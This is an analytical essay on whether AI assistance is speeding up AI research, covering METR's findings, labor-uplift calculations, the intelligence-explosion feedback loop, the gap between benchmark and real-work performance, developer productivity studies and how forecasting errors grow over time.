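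Cotra starts from effective compute, the combined effect of more computation and better algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year computation grows fourfold and better algorithms contribute another fourfold gain, so effective compute grows 16-fold. Doubling the pace would mean two years of growth in one, or 256-fold (16 × 16). If computation still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to contribute a 64-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (4 × 4 × 4) in one.

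More generally, let s be the share of normal growth that comes from algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. For models to improve r times as fast overall, algorithms must improve

a = 1 + (r − 1) / s

times as fast. For a doubling, a is 3 if algorithms normally provide half the growth and 2.5 if they provide two thirds. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 is therefore equivalent to a share between a half and two thirds. If the share were only one third, a would be 4. The calculation also assumes that an extra point on AECI always requires the same percentage increase in effective compute. If recent points have been easier to gain, algorithms have sped up by less.

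Because it is uncertain how large the overall speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3 for the next step. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so doubling their labor doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra represents this with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^α × K^(1−α)

Here L is research labor, K is computation for experiments and α is the relative importance of labor. Cotra assumes that both are equally important, so α is ½. If K follows its old trend, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of a takes a^(1/α) times as much labor, which is a² in this case. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

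The next table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions, if algorithms normally provide half of the growth in effective compute.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic speed-up | Labor uplift if α = ⅔ | Labor uplift if α = ½ | Labor uplift if α = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
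| 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 125 |

Even if α is exactly ½, the range METR considers plausible, 1.3 to 3, corresponds to a labor uplift anywhere from 2.6 to 25.

The Cobb–Douglas function also assumes that enough labor can always make up for limited computation. If the rate of progress were instead 2 / (1/L + 1/K), where L is labor, K is computation, and both start at 1, tripling labor alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and no amount of added labor could more than double it. If research worked this way, AI assistance couldn't have tripled the rate of algorithmic progress, and something else would have to explain part of the acceleration.

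If Anthropic's researchers had twice as much computation for experiments as the old trend implied, the estimated labor uplift needed for a threefold algorithmic speed-up would fall from 9 to 4.5. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which isn't quite the same as computation for experiments.

Cotra's final step is that ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort needed for the next, and algorithms that normally improve fourfold a year start improving twice as fast. After four months they are 1.6 times as efficient as they would have been at the normal pace, so researchers need 1.6 times as much effort to maintain the new pace. Effort rises with the square root of labor, so this takes about 2.5 times as much labor, which raises the required uplift from 4 to 10.

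After a year, the required uplift would be 64. If each doubling of efficiency made the next only 1.4 times as hard, the required uplift would be about 6 after four months and 16 after a year. If ideas didn't get harder, it would stay at 4.

### Are researchers really working ten times faster?

Cotra notes that tenfold is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October 2026, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But these estimates came from informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji, and METR gave them little weight.

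Other estimates are much lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People who complete more tasks may be choosing less valuable ones. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

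The amount of code people write is less subjective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that the eightfold increase still implies a more than twofold labor uplift from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold uplift from Anthropic's AI very unlikely.

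A tenfold uplift is also possible only if the work that AI can't speed up used to take no more than 10% of a researcher's time. If deciding what to try, interpreting results and talking to colleagues used to take 20% and still take as long, the uplift can't exceed fivefold, even if AI does everything else instantly.

This is a reason to doubt that AI alone has doubled the pace. In reverse, the calculation implies that a labor uplift of 3 would make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and models improve about 1.4 times as fast overall. The overall figure is towards the low end of METR's range, but it is also the ratio METR found when it included all developers.

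### Why Google DeepMind's evidence looks different

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

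That last figure is compatible with a large gain in productivity, because an engineer who spends ten minutes directing an AI system instead of a day writing code has still contributed to the change. The figure does suggest that people remained a bottleneck, since a company's staff can review and direct only so much code. DeepMind's steady index is stronger evidence against a large effect, at least at that company, because it measures the models rather than how people build them.

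The difference may be real. Anthropic's models have tended to be strongest at software, so its researchers may have had better coding agents, or used them earlier. But the same difference would appear if Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from something other than coding agents, such as reinforcement learning.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more like Anthropic. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

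Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need ever better AI just to keep improving at the old rate, so AI could account for much of the progress without speeding it up. Things may also have changed between October and late November. But an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence of a speed-up than a rising index would be.

### Could the feedback loop sustain itself?

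AI can speed up AI research for a while without starting an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one in less time. Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published five weeks before METR's report, that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but thinks that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that progress requires ever more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace.

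The formula from Cotra's calculation helps to explain what "sustain itself" means. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Suppose a 1% rise in A makes AI good enough to add ε% to effective research labor. With computation for experiments fixed,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αε − β)

The strength of the loop is the ratio αε/β. Below 1, each improvement speeds up the next by less than the added difficulty slows it, so growth slows unless something else keeps increasing. At 1, growth is steady, and above 1 it accelerates. With α at ½ and β at 1, each doubling of efficiency would have to quadruple research labor for the ratio to reach 1. Naam's estimate is equivalent to a ratio of about 0.1 to 0.2.

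A weak loop can still raise the pace. If staff and computation keep growing as before, and AI's contribution to labor depends only on A, algorithms eventually improve 1 / (1 − ratio) times as fast as they would without the loop. A ratio of 0.2 makes them improve 1.25 times as fast, 0.5 twice as fast and two thirds three times as fast. If AI caused the acceleration METR found, and the new pace lasts, the loop would have to be much stronger than Naam's. Larger training runs also make AI better at research, so a somewhat weaker loop could produce the same acceleration.

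But a large speed-up can also come from a single increase in labor, and then fade. Suppose α is ½, β is 1 and a company's algorithms normally improve fourfold a year. If AI quadruples the company's research labor once and gives no further boost, the algorithms at first improve twice as fast as normal. After six months they improve 1.33 times as fast, and after a year only 1.14 times, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. The company ends up about six months ahead of its old trend and stays there. For the first few months, its results would look much like those of a company with a strong loop.

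METR's report weakens one part of Naam's case, the claim that there were no signs of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the feedback loop is strong enough to cause runaway progress. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, wrote that its conclusion rests on many assumptions and that we will have to wait and see. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly even without an explosion.

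Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in about two years. Mowshowitz, who was already alarmed, didn't find it surprising. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra. That requires labor uplift to keep rising fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. In the earlier illustration, uplift had to rise 16-fold a year just to keep algorithmic progress at double speed. Uplift might rise that fast as AI approaches full automation of research, since each task it takes over is a larger share of the work still left to humans, but a few months of doubled progress are too little evidence that it will.

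Davidson (2026) takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report*, accepting METR's findings and asking what they imply for each part of the loop. Davidson concludes that more capable AI adds much more research labor than previously thought, but finds less new evidence about whether extra labor can keep raising research output without faster growth in computation. A doubling from labor alone would rule out the possibility that computation already sets the pace, but computation could still become a bottleneck later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers couldn't discover them any faster without more chips.

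Davidson also thought each unit of research effort might now produce slightly more progress, partly because reinforcement learning had been so productive. Someone who doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up has more reason to believe this, because the speed-up needs another explanation. Davidson considers an explosion more likely than before but far from certain, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, seems to be. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

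### What to watch for

Scores for Anthropic's next few models should show whether the company made a single jump or is still improving at a faster pace. dprkay reads the recent AECI trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. In six months, the score will rise by about 7 or 8 points if Anthropic returns to its old pace, or 14 or 15 if the faster pace continues. That difference should be visible if several models' scores follow the same trend.

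A strengthening loop would be harder to detect. If the pace rose steadily over the next year until it was 50% faster, AECI would gain about 36 points instead of 29, but after six months the difference would be only about 2 points. A faster but constant pace wouldn't prove there was a loop, because OpenAI's scores have followed a steeper, roughly straight line since 2024 without any obvious help from AI agents at the start.

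Other companies' results could help identify the cause. If AI agents are responsible, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should speed up as their researchers adopt equally capable ones, even without faster growth in computation or a new training method. OpenAI would then show a second acceleration after the one in 2024. If Anthropic was only late to benefit from reinforcement learning, OpenAI should stay on its existing trend. A new training method that spread quickly could produce the same pattern as agents, so timing would matter. Anthropic recorded when each internal model became available to most employees, and if agents are speeding up development, algorithmic progress should be faster some months after those dates.

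The most useful figure Anthropic could publish is how much computation it needs each year to reach the same level of capability. If AI is speeding up research, this amount should fall faster than before, and keep falling faster even as the easy ideas run out. An experiment would provide better evidence of whether AI is the cause. Anthropic could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest models and teams with year-old ones, give the teams equal computation, and compare how much each team's discoveries improve the next model.

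## Do faster benchmark gains show up in real work?

AI agents are getting better at real work, but they can handle much longer tasks on benchmarks. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but still failed at more than half of them. Among programmers generally, AI has increased code output far more than finished software. These results are good evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work today, but weak evidence about whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

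### What agents finish at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a study of how its research staff use coding agents. Unlike a benchmark, it covers real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
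|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's general approach. An AI classifier examined the tasks that staff had given to agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the success rates too high if failures are harder to recognise than successes. In September, OpenAI also counted a task as successful even if a person had stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. For the November comparison, it updated the method and counted only tasks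 that agents finished alone.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so success could rise simply because they learned which ones agents do well. OpenAI acknowledges this, and judging by its own figures, the effect could be large. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a company delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39%, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

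Staff used agents much more for monitoring over the year, according to the September report. But they also handed over longer and more complex tasks, which should have lowered the success rate. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation by rerunning the March tasks with its newest agents, using the same instructions and code.

Researchers clearly find the agents useful. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though a switch to more expensive models may explain part of the rise. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI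 says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The same researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Where do the ratios of 33 and 41 come from?

Three days after OpenAI's study came out, Naam argued that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which Naam took from data published with the Gemini 4 Argon model.

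For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR time horizon, which gives an estimate for models that METR hasn't measured precisely. For the company side, Naam estimates the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time in real use.

The lengths can be calculated from another of Naam's comparisons. The best models available on 1 September have a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one. Agents at OpenAI therefore reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about 9 minutes. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same company figures, the benchmark estimates for the companies' own models are 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

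A rough check supports the OpenAI figure. It fits METR's logistic curve to the October success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the bands in OpenAI's table. The log odds of success are −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7 hours, so they fall by 0.46 with each doubling of task length. At 80% success the log odds are 1.39, which is 1.55 higher than at 2.8 hours. Task length therefore has to halve about 3.4 times (1.55 / 0.46), to 16 minutes.

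The benchmark side is plausible too. METR's results put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at roughly 40 hours at 50% success. GPT-5's horizon was about 5.5 times shorter at 80% than at 50%, and the same ratio would give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 7.3 hours at 80%. That is 27 times as long as 16 minutes and 36 times as long as 12 minutes.

Converting from the Epoch index adds some uncertainty. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year while the time horizon has doubled every three to four months, so each doubling corresponds to 4 or 5 points. Epoch's change of method in November raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 3 points, enough to change the ratio by a factor of about 1.6. Even so, these data seem to imply a gap of roughly 20 to 50 times, if the two sides measure the same thing.

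### Are the two sides comparable?

METR's and OpenAI's estimates differ in several ways, and the most important may be whose time they count. METR times people who are new to the code, and Wiblin noted that an employee who knows it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an employee, a task that OpenAI lists at 12 minutes might take two hours by METR's measure. In that extreme case, the gap would shrink from 33 times to about 3.

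Some real tasks are also impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work, or for a result from data that no longer exists. Naam discusses this criticism and two others in an addendum. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80% success, however short the tasks. If exactly a fifth were impossible, agents in October would have succeeded at about 58% and 44% of the possible tasks in the two bands. The same curve would then put their 80% horizon at 44 minutes instead of 16.

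OpenAI's standard is stricter than METR's in another way. An agent that does six hours of useful work and needs one correction doesn't count as finishing alone, even though it has saved most of the person's time. METR's tasks come with clear and complete instructions, so there is less to correct. But researchers presumably avoid delegating tasks they expect agents to fail, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of their work.

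Measuring the gap in minutes may also exaggerate it. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. If the same is true at OpenAI, the step from 12 to 30 minutes requires little extra ability, and the rest of the gap, from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours, is only 13-fold.

The kind of work matters about as much as the difference between benchmarks and real use. The odds of success were 11 times higher for monitoring training runs than for writing the code that runs finished models. On the October curve, task length would have to differ 39-fold to change the odds that much, so no single time horizon describes OpenAI's research well.

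The other criticisms in Naam's addendum are that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Anthropic's lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark estimates. It could partly explain the larger ratios, which use the best model from any company. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and it supplied some of the ratings, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

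These differences could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because METR's staff and OpenAI's researchers both found that agents were weak at work that requires judgment.

### Does the gap say anything about the pace?

If AI time horizons were shorter on real work than on the benchmark by a constant factor, they would still double at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. An early version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) allowed for a tenfold error in the level of its time horizons, but still projected that within a decade, agents would do many of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

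But Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's published figures support this at some success rates but not others. The table uses the two-band calculation for both March and October.

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
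| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real tasks that agents could complete with 35% success grew almost as fast as it did for METR's tasks, but the length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew. One explanation is that agents have learned to attempt harder work without becoming much more dependable on easy work, which would support Naam's view.

Impossible tasks could produce the same pattern, because they limit the success rate however good the agents become, and the limit has the most effect near 80%. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, the doubling time at 80% would be about 6 months instead of 19. The 80% figures are also extrapolations from bands where agents failed most of the time. The data suggest that agents improved somewhat more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, but they can't show by how much.

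### More code than finished software

Studies of programmers follow the gains further, from writing code to releasing a product. In the best-known early experiment, in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, *93% of developers use AI coding tools*).

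That result is out of date. In early 2026, METR reported that newer models do speed developers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably with this kind of trial. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. This probably made the measured speed-up too small. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task was no longer a good measure of how much they got done. The 2025 trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much faster AI makes them.

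*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was just as large among the 246 developers active in both periods, so new staff don't explain it.

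Developers who know that managers are counting pull requests can split the same work into more of them. Two findings make this less worrying. Output rose most among the developers who used AI most, and the order itself explained little of the increase beyond that. The share of changes that the company later reversed also didn't rise. But neither finding shows that the company's products improved twice as fast.

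Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what happened after code was written. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people who hadn't. Commits, or saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

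Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports that developers started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise. However good apps become, though, total usage is hard to raise because people have only so many hours to spend on them.

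### Why the gains shrink on the way

Demirer and colleagues think human work has become the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A standard formula from economics shows what this implies. Let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the work that still depends on people, and suppose that both start at 1 and matter equally:

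output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A rises to 2.8, a gain of 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by at most 26%. But if people also did their part 10% faster, output would rise by 36% instead of 24%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the gap between commits and releases that the researchers measured.

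Code review still depends on people, and some of them seem to be doing less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, but the difference disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", however, the share reviewed by someone else fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Less review removes a bottleneck, so output can rise quickly, but more mistakes may get through.

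Companies also need time to adopt new tools and reorganise work around them. Steve Newman, of the blog Second Thoughts, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year, which is extraordinary for such a young technology but small if AI is as capable as benchmarks suggest. He took the low revenue as a sign that businesses were having trouble fitting AI in and that AI has weaknesses benchmarks miss. An *AI 2027* co-author thought stories of such trouble mattered little compared with how fast the revenue was growing. Both can be right, because Newman's argument is about how large AI's effects are and the reply is about how fast they are growing.

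### Why a lag fits both a slowdown and a speed-up

If effects trail capabilities by 18 months, today's effects mostly reflect the models of 18 months ago. If the best models had stopped improving in June 2026, businesses would still have had better tools to adopt until the end of 2027, and their results could have kept improving. If the models had instead begun to improve twice as fast in June, the results would have looked the same until then.

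A widening gap doesn't settle the matter either. If real work always trailed benchmarks by 18 months, benchmark tasks would be 6 times as long as real ones when task length doubles every seven months, but 32 times as long when it doubles every 3.6 months. The gap that Naam describes could therefore have grown because benchmark progress sped up, even if the delay stayed the same. The gap could also have grown because developers trained their models for benchmark-like tasks, in which case real work may never catch up.

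The delay itself can change as well. If capability at time t is C(t) and effects trail it by L(t), then

slope of effects = C′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

where L′ is how fast the delay is growing. If the delay lengthens by three months over a year, because reviewers are falling behind for instance, effects improve at only three quarters of the pace at which capabilities did. If companies get quicker at adopting new models and the delay shrinks by three months a year, effects improve 1.25 times as fast as capabilities did. Effects could then speed up even while progress at the frontier was slowing.

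## What does the compounding-error analogy say, and when does it hold?

A common analogy compares a forecaster to a ship's navigator. A ship that leaves port one degree off course stays close to its route at first but misses a distant destination by many miles. People warn that a small mistake about the course of AI progress will grow in the same way. The warning is sound for some kinds of forecasting error, although the ship is a poor example of compounding.

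Navigators have a rule of thumb for the ship. As Boating's *Remember the Navigation “Rule of 60”* explains, a one-degree error puts a boat about one nautical mile off track after 60 nautical miles. The exact formula is

distance off track = distance travelled × tan(error in heading)

The tangent of one degree is about 1/57, which is close enough to 1/60 for mental arithmetic. A one-degree error over 2,450 miles, roughly the distance from New York to Los Angeles, comes to about 43 miles on a flat map.

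Dieter Uchtdorf, a church leader who had taught pilots, used a longer journey in his sermon *A Matter of a Few Degrees* (Ensign, 2008). He said that an aircraft flying around the equator one degree off course would be almost 500 miles away when it returned to its starting longitude. The formula gives about 435 miles if the pilot holds the same wrong compass bearing throughout. A pilot who flew straight ahead would never be more than 69 miles from the equator and would return to the starting point, because a straight path on a globe is a circle.

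The sermon's main example is a sightseeing flight that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing all 257 people on board. Someone had changed the flight coordinates by two degrees, and the pilots didn't know. These were degrees of longitude, which are close together near the pole, and the change put the aircraft 28 miles from where the pilots believed it was. The same error would have been harmless over open sea.

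### Growing is not the same as compounding

The ship's error grows in proportion to the distance travelled, by about 92 feet every mile. A compounding error grows by a percentage of itself, like interest on a debt, so each mile would add more than the last.

An error in a growth rate does compound. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today, and a forecaster expects that length to double every seven months when it will really double every four. After T months, the true length divided by the forecast is

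2^(T/4) / 2^(T/7) = 2^(3T/28)

| Time from now | Forecast (doubling every 7 months) | Outcome (doubling every 4 months) | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 64 hours | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 35 hours | 512 hours | 14 |
| 4 years | 116 hours | 4,096 hours | 35 |

The error grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. On a logarithmic axis, the same two forecasts are straight lines from one starting point, and the gap between them widens by a steady 1.3 doublings a year, as in the ship analogy. The error compounds only after converting doublings back into hours.

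The error also stops compounding if the question is about dates. Going from one hour to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. These take 52 months at the slower rate and 30 at the faster one. So the forecaster whose estimate of task length four years from now was wrong by a factor of 35 is wrong by 22 months about when AI will complete month-long tasks. Each further doubling adds only three months to that error.

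The two ways of stating the error are equally correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The error in the date matters to someone deciding when a safeguard has to be ready, while the factor of 35 matters to someone designing a safeguard for a fixed date, who needs to know what AI will be able to do by then.

### Level, slope and shape errors

On a logarithmic scale, if a forecaster's level, slope and shape errors are a, b and c, and T is the forecast distance, then

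total error = a + bT + ½cT²

The level error a stays the same size however far ahead we forecast. The slope error b grows in proportion to the distance, like the ship's error, and the shape error c grows with the square of the distance.

For example, a forecaster might think that AI can now do one-hour tasks and that the length of task it can do will keep doubling every four months. The table shows when AI would be able to do tasks that take a work-month and a work-year (2,000 hours) if the forecaster were wrong in only one respect.

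| What is actually true | 167-hour tasks | 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 30 months | 44 months |
| Level: AI can now do only 30-minute tasks | 34 months | 48 months |
| Slope: the doubling time is 7 months | 52 months | 77 months |
| Shape: the first doubling takes 4 months, and each one after it takes 10% longer than the last | 41 months | 74 months |

The twofold level error shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, or four months, at both milestones. The slope error shifts it by 22 months at the first milestone, a work-month, and by 33 at the second, a work-year. The shape error shifts it half as much as the slope error at a work-month, nearly as much at a work-year, and more by the twelfth doubling. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AI would reach the two milestones after 22 and 27 months.

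In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR could allow for a tenfold error in the length of tasks AI can complete because it would shift the date AI reaches a given level by only about two years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the old rate and 13 at the newer one. But METR also put the trend at between one and four doublings a year. Within that range, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work could take anywhere from 22 months to more than seven years, so the trend's slope was a far bigger source of uncertainty than the current level.

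Real level errors have usually been smaller than tenfold. METR (2026) said in January that its error bars had typically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the latest models. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With a four-month doubling time, later milestones would arrive about six months late if the true value were at the bottom of that interval, and about eight months early if it were at the top.

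However, level errors can cause slope errors, because a slope is calculated from the difference between levels. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and the latest measurement is half the true value. Comparing it with an accurate measurement from a year earlier gives two doublings instead of three, so the doubling time appears to be six months. Comparing it with an accurate measurement from four years earlier gives 11 doublings instead of 12, or a doubling time of 4.4 months. A longer record therefore reduces the slope error, provided that the pace hasn't changed during it.

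A level error can compound by itself if the rate of growth depends on the level, as it would if better AI sped up AI research. Suppose again that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. A developer that is secretly one doubling ahead of this path has twice the path's time horizon today, 2.8 times after one year, and 6.6 times after two. Dasey's *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* describes something similar in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small measurement errors grow into large prediction errors. Under steady exponential growth, a developer with twice the time horizon today would still have twice the time horizon ten years later.

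Shape errors are the hardest to rule out in advance, because people can make plausible arguments for a bend before any data could show one. One such argument, which a commenter on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also made, is that very long tasks require few extra skills. This implies ever-faster growth only if AI keeps learning skills at a constant rate, and the last skills may well be the slowest to learn.

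### How errors grew for other technologies

The best evidence on how fast such errors grow comes from technologies with decades of price data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from a generalised version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

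yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes and assumes that costs will keep changing at that rate. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. These shocks are permanent in a random walk, because an unexpectedly cheap year becomes the starting point for the next. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The variance of their sum grows in proportion to τ, so the typical error grows only with the square root of τ. Even a forecaster who knew the true drift would face this error.

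The second term, τ²/m, comes from getting the drift wrong, and corresponds to the ship's heading error. Past shocks distort the estimate of μ, but less so when it averages over more years. The forecast repeats the remaining error every year in the same direction, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past changes, error in the estimated drift accounts for τ/(m + τ) of the variance. With five past changes, that share is a sixth at one year, half at five years and four fifths at twenty. The typical error rises about ninefold, from 1.1K at one year to 10K at twenty. If the forecaster knew the true drift, it would rise about 4.5-fold.

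Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from many past dates for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five yearly changes before the forecast date. Many of these forecasts overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks tend to carry over into the following year, so they cancel less. They added a number to the model for this carryover, and with a value of 0.63 the model matched the errors well at nearly every distance. But they had chosen that value to match the errors, and estimates from the individual technologies averaged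 about 0.25, too low to account for them. The test is therefore good evidence that errors grow with distance as predicted, but weaker evidence that carryover explains their size.

Forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most used in the main tests. This suggests that the trends were fairly stable. Some technologies changed course abruptly, and the measured errors include those cases, but the breaks were too small or too rare to make forecasting useless. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to check.

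The formula also gives the probability that a trend will fail. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond calculated a roughly 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

AI may well be harder to forecast than these technologies. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 others whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their data, with its cost halving about every ten months. AI's time horizon has been doubling in less than half that time.

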